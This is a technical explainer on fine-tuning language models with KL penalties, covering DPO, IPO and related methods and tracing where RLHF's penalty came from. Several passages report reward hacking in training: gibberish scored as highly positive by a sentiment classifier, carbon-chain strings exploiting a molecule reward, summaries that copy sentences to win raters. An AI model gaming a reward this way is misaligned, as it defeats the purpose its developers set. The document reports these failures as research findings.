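The simplest way to do this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A developer samples several replies to each prompt, keeps those that pass a test, and trains the model to imitate them. Replies that pass have weight 1, and the rest have weight 0. If the test checks answers to mathematics problems, the target is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, which is also the limit of the tilted distribution as β falls to zero.

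Developers often repeat the process with the improved model, a form of self-training. If the policy matched the first target exactly, it would already pass every time, and conditioning on success again would not change it. In practice, a later round can correct an imperfect fit and supply solutions to problems that the first model never solved. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring reply instead of every correct one, each round changes the target, as in the table of four rounds.

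Training only on accepted replies again weights prompts unevenly. With ten attempts at each problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine examples on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time contributes 0.1. Capping the number of examples per problem helps, but a problem where all ten attempts failed still contributes none. Failed attempts aren't used in training, so a wrong reply becomes less likely only because the accepted ones take up more of the probability. If only the final answer is checked, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer is also accepted.

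### Choosing the target first

In distribution matching, the developer writes down a target distribution, up to the unknown normalizing constant Z, and then trains the policy to approximate it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Its main example of what distribution matching offers comes from Khalifa and others, who specified that half of a model's texts should mention women while keeping the model as close as possible to the original.

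Let P(y) be the target before normalization. The algorithm samples texts from the current policy, gives each the weight P(y)/p(y), and raises the probability of each in proportion to its weight. This is weighted regression with the correction that keeps the target fixed. The weights can vary enormously, which makes training noisy. Korbak and colleagues borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, a baseline, which is a number to subtract from every weight. The average weight is Z, and subtracting it leaves

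P(y)/p(y) − Z = Z ( t(y)/p(y) − 1 ).

The result is positive for texts that the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often, so training can now lower probabilities as well as raise them. In experiments on controlling topic, sentiment and gender balance, the baseline brought the models closer to their targets with fewer samples and made training with small batches more stable.

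Korbak and colleagues write that a reward for single texts cannot express a goal such as gender balance. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak calls distribution matching "strictly more general" than RLHF. Both statements need qualifying, because a reward for single texts can produce a chosen balance. Suppose the original model q mentions women in 20% of texts. The closest distribution with 50% multiplies the odds of a mention by four, and at β = 1 a reward of log 4 = 1.39 for each text that mentions women produces that distribution. More generally, any target t that gives nonzero probability to the same texts as q is the tilted distribution for the reward β log(t(y)/q(y)).

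Distribution matching requires a developer to know less, because they can state the desired share and let the algorithm work out the adjustment. The reward of 1.39 produces an even balance only for this reference model, but for a model that already mentions women in 40% of texts, the same reward raises the share to 73%.

The original method handled models that write without a prompt. Korbak's thesis extends it to translation, summarization and code generation, where each prompt has its own target and its own Z. It also applies conditioning to pretraining, by training a model from the start to imitate web text conditioned on scores for how well the text fits human preferences. Models trained this way were better aligned and harder to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with the other pretraining objectives Korbak tested.

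### Scale, coverage and fresh samples

All the exponential methods need rewards on a meaningful scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that the scales of the reward and the KL penalty are arbitrary relative to each other, which makes β hard to choose, so they fix the permitted divergence instead, as Peters and colleagues did. Doubling the rewards then doubles the computed temperature and leaves the policy unchanged. The designer still has to choose the divergence limit, but it is in nats, which do not depend on the reward scale.

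Rewards from a Bradley-Terry model have a natural scale, because the exponential of a reward difference is the odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reference model's odds by the rater's odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the rater's odds, so if raters prefer one reply to another 73% of the time, its odds over the other reply rise by a factor of 22,000. An error of the same size in the reward difference has the same effect. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* limits this effect by capping the weights, though this also changes the target.

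The samples also have to include good actions. Peters and colleagues used their method to choose among stored strokes for a simulated table-tennis robot. When the starting policy hit the ball successfully about 24% of the time, the method quickly settled at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%. Part of that gap may reflect the higher initial success rate, but the first result shows that repeatedly drawing new samples doesn't guarantee that the method will overcome a poor starting policy.

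Coverage becomes harder as the number of possible actions grows, because almost all the weight falls on a few samples. *FLAG* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) addresses this for robots by sampling only near an action that the current policy proposes, then moving the proposal towards the weighted average of those samples. In a simple task with four goals, this method learned with two samples per update, while methods that sampled from the whole range of actions failed with eight or fewer. The method has no direct equivalent for text, because paragraphs can't be averaged the way robot actions can.

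The methods with moving references assume fresh samples after each update. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* can also learn from a fixed dataset, in which case the policies that produced the data remain the reference throughout. On a physical robot, collecting each sample takes time and wears the hardware, but the reward measures what happened. A language model can produce new replies easily, but in standard RLHF the frozen reward model scores them all, so later rounds add no new human judgement.

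## How preference optimization follows from the same solution

A frozen reward model contains no information about the raters beyond the comparisons in its training data, so a developer might hope to train the policy on those comparisons directly, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. DPO inverts the tilted-distribution formula that weighted regression uses to turn rewards into a policy, and so expresses the rewards in terms of the policy.

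### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution, p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p(y) / q(y) ) + β log Z.

This is path consistency applied to a whole reply. It doesn't look useful yet, because Z is still a sum over all possible replies. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, and both have the same Z. Write w for the reply that the rater preferred and l for the other one. Subtracting cancels β log Z:

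r(w) − r(l) = β log( p(w) / q(w) ) − β log( p(l) / q(l) ).

Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(w beats l) = σ( β log( p(w) / q(w) ) − β log( p(l) / q(l) ) ).

Up to this point, p has been the optimal policy for a known reward. In the last step, Rafailov and colleagues treat p as the unknown. They put the policy in training in its place and adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

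L(p) = −average of log σ( β log( p(w) / q(w) ) − β log( p(l) / q(l) ) ).

The average runs over the comparisons in the dataset. This is logistic regression, so training needs no reward model and no sampling.

The quantity β log(p(y)/q(y)) is the policy's implicit reward, written r̂(y). In the opening example, replies A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policy at β = 1 gives them implicit rewards of −0.684, 0.316 and 1.316. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.684, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift can put any reward function into this form. A policy that can represent every distribution can therefore express any preferences that a separate reward model could.

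The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β × average of σ( r̂(l) − r̂(w) ) [ ∇ log p(w) − ∇ log p(l) ].

A training step follows the negative gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The factor in front of the bracket scales this change. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred reply's implicit reward is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. If raters choose C over B 73% of the time, the updates in the two directions balance when C's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, which is the true difference. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate into poor text.

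### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose the dataset compares only B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss is lowest when

p(C) / p(B) = (0.1 / 0.2) × e = 1.359.

The loss does not depend on the total probability of B and C, or on how much is left for A. All the policies below except the reference model have the lowest possible loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
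|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 |
| Trained with independent logits | 0.710 | 0.123 | 0.167 | 0.46 |
| Trained with linked logits | 0.916 | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.13 |

Logits are the numbers that a model exponentiates and normalizes to get probabilities. If each reply's logit is a separate parameter, gradient descent raises C's by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, which gives the third row. In a neural network, replies share parameters, so if B and C are nearly the same sentence, a change that lowers B's logit by 2 might also lower C's by 1. This also widens the gap by the required amount, and it gives the last row. There, C, the preferred reply, has lost half its probability, and A, which nobody rated, has gained what B and C lost.

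Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO can reduce the probability of preferred replies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe experiments in which preferred replies became less likely while their lead over rejected ones grew, and analyses showing that a single gradient step can have this effect. The drop improves the model if the probability moves to good replies outside the dataset, but nothing in the loss favours those replies over bad ones.

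A reward model trained on the same comparisons also gets no direct information about A. The last row of the table is the exact optimum for a reward model that correctly scores C one point above B but scores A two points above B. Unlike DPO, which never samples A, PPO has a second stage in which it samples A, scores it with the reward model, and applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy produces. The policy therefore benefits if the reward model has learned something general about bad replies.

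Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, using their own alternative to DPO. The data cover only two of three actions, and infinitely many policies minimize the loss. They prove that the alternative has a unique solution if the comparisons cover exactly the replies that the reference model can produce, but no text dataset comes close to meeting that condition.

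### Reading the model token by token

The derivation treats a whole reply as one action. In a 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and others applied it to single tokens, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, restate the result. In the soft Bellman equations, the optimal policy is

p(a|s) = q(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ),

where s is the text so far and a is the next token. Taking logarithms shows that β times the model's logit for a token equals Q(s, a) + β log q(a|s), apart from a constant shared by all tokens at that position. The logits therefore act as a soft action-value function, with the reference model's log-probability counted as part of the reward.

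Summing over the tokens of a reply gives its implicit reward:

Σ β log( p(a|s) / q(a|s) ) = Σ [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ].

When each token leads to only one next text s′, Q(s, a) equals the token's reward plus V(s′). Summing Q(s, a) − V(s) over the tokens then cancels the intermediate soft values, as in path consistency, and leaves the total reward minus β log Z. In the earlier two-token example, the first B has a log-ratio of 0.595 although its own reward is 0, because a log-ratio measures a token's advantage (how much Q(s, a) exceeds V(s)) rather than its reward.

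Replacing Q(s, a) with the reward plus V(s′) requires deterministic transitions. If a token can lead to several next states, Q(s, a) includes the average of V over all of them, but the transcript contains only one. The difference between that state's value and the average is due to chance, and it remains in the sum.

Suppose a model can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or run a search that earns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Both options have an average reward of 1. A searched answer beats one from memory almost every time when the search succeeds and 27% of the time when it fails, or 34% overall. DPO on the tokens the model wrote would therefore rate searching 0.65 below answering from memory. PPO with an accurate reward model would average the rewards and rate the two options equally.

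### When raters agree

The Bradley-Terry model turns a preference probability P into a reward gap of log(P/(1 − P)), which grows without limit as P approaches 1. A KL penalty can restrain a policy only if this gap is finite, so Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to certain.

This can happen even when people disagree about which reply is better. If 80% of people prefer a reply, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Preference datasets often have a single label per pair, so every observed preference is 100% or 0%. A policy that can fit each pair separately will then drive the rejected reply's probability towards zero, whatever β is.

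Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training has the same problem in principle but is less affected in practice. Developers regularize the reward model or otherwise fit the labels imperfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the penalty still works, but this unintended protection is lost when training skips the reward model.

The proposed remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), keeps the KL penalty but changes the score to maximize. A reply's score is now the probability, with no logarithm taken, that a rater prefers it to a random reply from the distribution that supplied the data. The method therefore doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model or any other assumption that preferences fit on one scale. The solution is again a tilted distribution, but because the score lies between 0 and 1, the tilt can change the odds between two replies by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

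IPO also trains on comparisons directly. Its loss is

average of [ log( p(w) / q(w) ) − log( p(l) / q(l) ) − 1/(2β) ]².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred reply's lead grows, while IPO's loss starts rising again once the lead passes 1/(2β). The table shows each method's result for two replies that are equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the data.

| Raters who prefer the first reply | Bradley-Terry reward gap | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
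|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The last four columns give the first reply's probability. Because IPO's scores are probabilities, the same β means different things in the two methods, so the comparison that matters is down each column.

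Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training small policies with three actions, though they tested no language models. When one action had won all its comparisons, DPO moved all the probability to it at every β they tried. They also report that, at every β, DPO entirely removes an action that has no wins in the dataset. Such actions are common in real data, because many replies appear only once and may never win. IPO, by contrast, stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

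The fix loses information about how strong a preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, whether the preferred reply is slightly or vastly better. Disagreement between raters would shrink the average target for close calls if each pair had many labels, but it can't when each pair has only one.

### Changing other steps of the derivation

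IPO still uses the tilted distribution but not the Bradley-Terry model. Other methods drop the reference model, which changes the formula for the implicit reward.

The simplest version uses β log p(y) in place of β log(p(y)/q(y)). The same derivation then holds with a uniform reference, so the target is a maximum-entropy policy. In the example with B and C, training moves the ratio p(C)/p(B) towards e ≈ 2.718 instead of 1.359. The pretrained model affects the result only as the starting point of training, though this effect can still be strong because training changes a large network only to a limited extent.

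SimPO, a method from 2024, also divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes an advantage that the unscaled sum gives to replies of some lengths. In the derivation, this gives each reply its own β, inversely proportional to its length. β log Z then differs between replies of different lengths, so it no longer cancels. SimPO's loss may work well, but minimizing it doesn't solve the KL-penalized problem.

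Some methods never used the derivation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, SLiC-HF, which appeared at about the same time as DPO. It penalizes the policy until log p(w) exceeds log p(l) by a fixed margin. This penalty replaces both the logistic model of the rater and the formula for the reward. A second term, which DPO's loss lacks, raises the absolute probability of a good reply by training the model to imitate it.

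Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply instead of a comparison between two, and such ratings are much easier to collect. With only one reply, there is no second Z to subtract, so KTO has to compare the implicit reward with an estimated baseline. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO as maximizing a utility measure from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

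Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that the derivation also assumes a fixed β and a fixed reference. They adjust β for each pair during training, depending on whether a slightly different β would separate the two replies better. Both replies in a pair share the same β, so Z still cancels. But training no longer has a single target, since different pairs now move the model towards the optimal policies for different penalties. They report better results than DPO and most of its variants on standard chatbot tests.

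### Do direct and two-stage training reach the same policy?

Under ideal conditions, DPO yields the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy for it. By the derivation above, the Bradley-Terry loss of any reward function r equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for r. The two methods therefore minimize the same loss, one over reward functions and the other over policies. Azar and colleagues prove that the resulting policies match without assuming that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof assumes only that the loss has a minimum, which rules out infinite rewards, and that the policy can represent every distribution.

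Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred reply of every pair the higher probability. The opening example contradicts this. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time, yet the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.353 and B only 0.274, because the reference model strongly favours A. Z cancels regardless of which reply is more probable, so with comparisons between all three replies, DPO's loss still has its minimum at exactly this policy.

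Their paper is right that, under the target both methods share, an optimal policy can still rank a worse reply first. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the same point about IPO, whose margin may be too small to overcome the reference model's bias. Yang, Zhang and colleagues respond by adding a constraint that favours the preferred reply in absolute terms. This changes the objective, and it is an odd demand to make of text, because a careful 200-token answer will almost always be less probable, as a whole, than the single word "Yes".

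The equivalence fails when the policy can't represent every distribution, and no real network can. Gopalan and colleagues show how badly it fails using three replies, D, E and F, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model makes them equally likely. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can therefore raise the probability of D only by lowering that of E, and vice versa.

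Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. Raters prefer D, so DPO raises θ until D's implicit reward is 1 above F's. At β = 1, this gives D a probability of 0.67 and E, the best reply, only 0.09. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, giving E a probability of about 0.67 and an average reward of about 1.4. DPO fails here even though the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, their number is unlimited, and the reference model covers every reply.

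DPO selects the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the comparisons in the dataset, with frequent comparisons counting most. PPO selects the available policy with the highest penalized reward. If the ideal policy is available, both select it. Otherwise they select different policies, and DPO's result depends on which pairs were collected. If most comparisons had been between D and E, DPO would have favoured E.

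Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free parameter to the implicit reward of each reply in the dataset. These parameters absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a constraint keeps them from absorbing anything else. They prove that the result approaches the two-stage solution when β is large. In tests on three small language models, AuxDPO was better than DPO at telling good replies from bad ones.

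Real reward models have limits too. Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can be better |

They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, using another model's scores as the true reward. They compared two-stage training with online DPO, which collects labels on fresh samples from the policy. Two-stage training did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and worse when they restricted the reward model.

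With limited data, the two methods also differ in how much they have to learn. In the two-token example, the reward is simply 2 for BB. The policy must also learn that a first B is worth 0.823, which depends on how often the reference model follows one B with another. If that happened half the time instead of a fifth, the value would be 1.43. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on k out of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is roughly 69 and d is 1,000, ignoring constants. The reward model has this advantage only when the reward is simple and the estimator exploits that simplicity.

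Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reach a similar explanation from experiments. They first prove that the two routes give the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and the best policy is available. A reward model cannot add information about human preferences, so by this reasoning the second stage should waste computation.

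They then tried to reproduce those conditions on a summarization task, training a reward model and a policy from the same network on the same comparisons. For the second stage they used online DPO instead of PPO, so that both routes used the same optimizer. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. This clearly beat ordinary DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels. That second result is harder to interpret because the trained policy also became the new reference, which allows more change. The first comparison kept the original reference, so it doesn't have this problem.

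Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online stage made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimization easier. They favour the view that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this view, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and the second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

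## The documentary record of who borrowed what

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective they say they took from two papers by Natasha Jaques and others. The earlier of the two cites Todorov and Kappen, so the KL penalty in language-model training can be traced through citations to control theory. The trail is thin because most authors along it credited only the work just before theirs. The objective's exact solution reached DPO by a different route, mainly through robotics.

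### A trained network becomes the prior

In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Jaques and colleagues wanted to make a network's melodies less dull and repetitive without losing what it had learned from 30,000 songs. They introduce KL control as a branch of optimal control, citing Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik, and say that they "take inspiration" from two methods, Rawlik's Ψ-learning and Fox's G-learning. Rawlik and Fox are therefore the direct sources, and Todorov and Kappen are indirect ones.

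Jaques and colleagues also state that they replaced the previous round's policy in Ψ-learning, and the uniform policy in G-learning, with a network trained on real data. They describe their work as the first to use these methods to improve such a network. They argue that a few rules from music theory cannot define a good melody, so the data must supply whatever the rules leave out.

In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches, and further training brought this close to zero. A version trained on the rules alone, with no prior, drifted until the original network gave its notes a typical probability of 1 in 38, the same as picking at random from the 38 options. Listeners preferred melodies from all three versions that used a prior over those from the original network.

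One of those three versions had no KL penalty and only added log q to the reward. Listeners rated it about as highly as Ψ-learning and higher than G-learning. Jaques and colleagues sampled from its value estimates instead of always choosing the best note, which restored variety that its objective did not encourage. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a trained prior than for using a KL penalty.

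In a second experiment, with molecules, the reward was flawed. The model could score well by writing a very long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for such strings. The share of valid molecules eventually rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but an overall score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

### Learning from old conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) moved from melodies to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained a new chatbot on a fixed collection of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The new chatbot could not try out replies of its own while learning.

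The penalty was also meant to counter Q-learning's tendency to overrate replies that the data hardly cover. A learner that cannot try those replies cannot correct this error, but penalizing departures from a pretrained language model keeps the chatbot close to ordinary text. The rewards came mostly from signs of enjoyment, such as laughter or positive sentiment in the person's next message, but the chatbot also earned a reward for asking questions.

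Ninety crowd workers then talked with the retrained chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The three versions with KL control averaged totals of 14.0, 14.4 and 14.7, compared with 10.6, 11.1 and 11.9 for the three without it. One of the versions without KL control asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit.

The penalty kept reinforcement learning from spoiling the chatbot. According to a footnote, people reacted better to the resulting chatbot than to the pretrained model it started from, but they did not rate its quality higher. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their rewards missed much of what makes a conversation good.

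### OpenAI adopts the penalty

Two months later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) linked this work to modern language models. The OpenAI team trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles, and wrote, "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". No one on the team had coauthored either of the earlier papers, and the team thanked no one who had, which suggests that they took the idea from reading the papers rather than from collaboration.

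Ziegler and colleagues borrowed selectively from Jaques and colleagues, who had argued that asking users for explicit feedback does not scale. Their chatbot trained on users' up and down votes had a total rating of 13.0, compared with 15.4 for one trained on sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless paid people for explicit comparisons, a method that Paul Christiano and others had used in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. They also replaced Jaques and colleagues' Q-learning variants with PPO.

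They give three reasons for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus.
- It keeps the policy where the reward model is valid.
- In the style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task.

Raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In one experiment, a model trained without the KL penalty learned to write gibberish such as "Love this ride instantly". The reward came from a classifier that estimated how positive a text was, and it gave this one a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish, so keeping the text readable required the information in the reference model, not just randomness.

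The penalty also does not depend on what the reward represents. A coding error once reversed the sign of the reward while training still favoured natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

Runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

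β_new = β × (1 + 0.1e),

where e is the relative gap between the measured and the target divergence, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. The largest possible change is 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. As in relative entropy policy search, the developer chooses a divergence and the algorithm finds the temperature. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text.

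Raters preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training worked less well for summarization, where the model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so a penalty for diverging from it could do little to prevent copying.

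### Fewer reasons for the same term

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the formula and credited the dialogue study for it. Six of the nine authors had worked on the previous paper. The team improved the quality of the labels, and people preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

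Stiennon and colleagues give only two reasons for the penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, and it guards against the limits of the reward model. They omit the third, which makes sense because their raters judged the whole summary and not just its style. The reference also changed to a model already fine-tuned on summaries, so the penalty favoured good summaries as well as natural text.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues keep only one of the earlier reasons for the penalty, which is to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. They credit their procedure to Ziegler and Stiennon, and cite the dialogue study only as an example of learning from human feedback in dialogue.

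The InstructGPT paper also reports that performance on public language benchmarks fell despite the penalty. To counter this, it adds a term to the objective that rewards the model for giving high log-probability to text from its original training data. Maximizing the average log-probability minimizes the forward KL from the training data to the model. InstructGPT's objective therefore combines a reverse KL to the supervised fine-tuned model with, in effect, a forward KL to the original training data.

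| Paper | Reference model | Stated reasons for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Network trained on melodies or molecules | Keep what it learned from data; keep variety; do not rely on the reward alone |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Pretrained dialogue model | Avoid overrated, unfamiliar replies; keep language realistic; keep variety |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2, also fine-tuned on books for the style tasks | Entropy bonus; stay where the reward model is valid; keep text coherent and on topic |
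| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Model fine-tuned on summaries | Entropy bonus; stay where the reward model is valid |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Model fine-tuned on example replies | Reduce over-optimization of the reward model |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Usually the fine-tuned model | Stay where the reward model is accurate; keep variety |

Over these years, the emphasis moved from protecting the knowledge in the reference model to guarding against errors in the reward. These aims are related, but a perfect reward would make the penalty unnecessary only if reward errors were the sole problem. The penalty would still be useful if the reference model contained knowledge that the reward did not measure.

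### Two lines of credit in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues cite *Sequence Tutor* and a 2020 follow-up to the dialogue study for the objective. They cite four other papers for its solution: Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression, *Advantage-Weighted Regression* by Peng and others, and two papers on distribution matching for language models, by Korbak and others and by Go and others. They cite Levine's tutorial separately, when they use control as inference to explain why PPO can be unstable.

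The credit to Peters and Schaal is generous, since their method had no explicit KL penalty, but it reflects the part weighted regression played in the project's discussions. According to the statement of contributions, Archit Sharma "initiated the discussion on using weighted regression methods as an alternative to PPO" and wrote an early analysis connecting those methods to DPO. Rafael Rafailov, in discussions with Eric Mitchell, proposed reward models that score text token by token, and he derived the DPO objective.

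The table below lists the earlier work on KL-regularized control and control as inference that each paper cites. "Kappen" refers to the paper by Kappen, Gómez and Opper on control as inference that Jaques and others cite.

| Paper | Todorov | Kappen | Rawlik | Ziebart | Levine's tutorial | Peters and Schaal | Papers by Jaques and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet published | No | None |
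| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2017 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No | No | 2017 and 2019 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Two from 2017, one from 2019 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No | No | No | 2019 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2017 and 2020 |

The control theorists disappear from these lists between July and September 2019, when OpenAI adopted the penalty. In 2023, DPO again cited some of the older literature, on robotics and control as inference but not on linearly solvable control.

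### People who worked in both fields

A missing citation does not show that the authors were unaware of a work. Chelsea Finn, one of the three supervisors of the DPO paper, published *Guided Cost Learning* with Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel in 2016. That paper extends Ziebart's maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to neural networks, so Finn certainly knew Ziebart's work, although the DPO paper does not cite it.

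Levine's name appears throughout this record. *Sequence Tutor* thanks Levine, Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap for discussions of reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control. Shixiang Gu, who co-wrote both of the earlier papers with Jaques, had published on Q-learning with Levine and Lillicrap in 2016. Levine also co-wrote *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, so two of the works that Rafailov and colleagues cite for the theory are his.

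Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, first author on the paper that introduced IPO, was a doctoral student in Kappen's group. In 2012 he, Gómez and Kappen published *Dynamic Policy Programming*, which penalizes divergence from the previous policy much as Ψ-learning does. Rémi Munos co-wrote both the IPO paper and *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, whose first author, Abdolmaleki, later applied the same kind of probabilistic reasoning to preference data in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* (2024).

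These careers explain why the later theory of preference optimization looks so much like control theory, but not where RLHF got its KL penalty, because Azar, Munos and Abdolmaleki published their work on preferences after the penalty was standard. The main evidence of personal contact before 2019 is Gu's co-authorship and the acknowledgment of Levine, both of which connect to Jaques's papers rather than to OpenAI.

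### Other possible origins

The penalty might instead have come from trust-region methods. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and others introduced in 2015, limits the KL divergence between successive policies so that no update changes the policy too much. Schulman and others later developed PPO, a simpler successor, and he also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Jaques and colleagues list TRPO as a well-known example of KL control.

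A trust region moves with the policy, so it limits the size of each step but not how far the policy moves in total. Ziegler and colleagues used both PPO and a penalty for diverging from a fixed model, which would make little sense if the two served the same purpose. They cite Jaques's papers for the penalty and do not cite TRPO.

The 2017 paper on PPO is a likely model for the adjustable β. It describes a variant that raises or lowers a KL coefficient to keep each update near a target divergence. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI adjust β in the same way to keep the policy near a target divergence from a fixed reference. They don't say where they got the method, but they were using PPO and cite that paper.

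Earlier reinforcement learning for text is another possible source of RLHF's methods. From about 2015, researchers trained translation and summarization models to maximize automatic scores, such as overlap with a human translation. They treated words as actions and started from a network trained by imitation, as RLHF does. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as a convergence of this work with general methods for learning from human preferences.

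That description fits most of the procedure but omits the penalty. According to Jaques and colleagues, the earlier text methods used the imitation-trained network only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what it had learned. They presented the fixed prior as their solution to this problem, so it would be odd to trace the penalty to those earlier methods.

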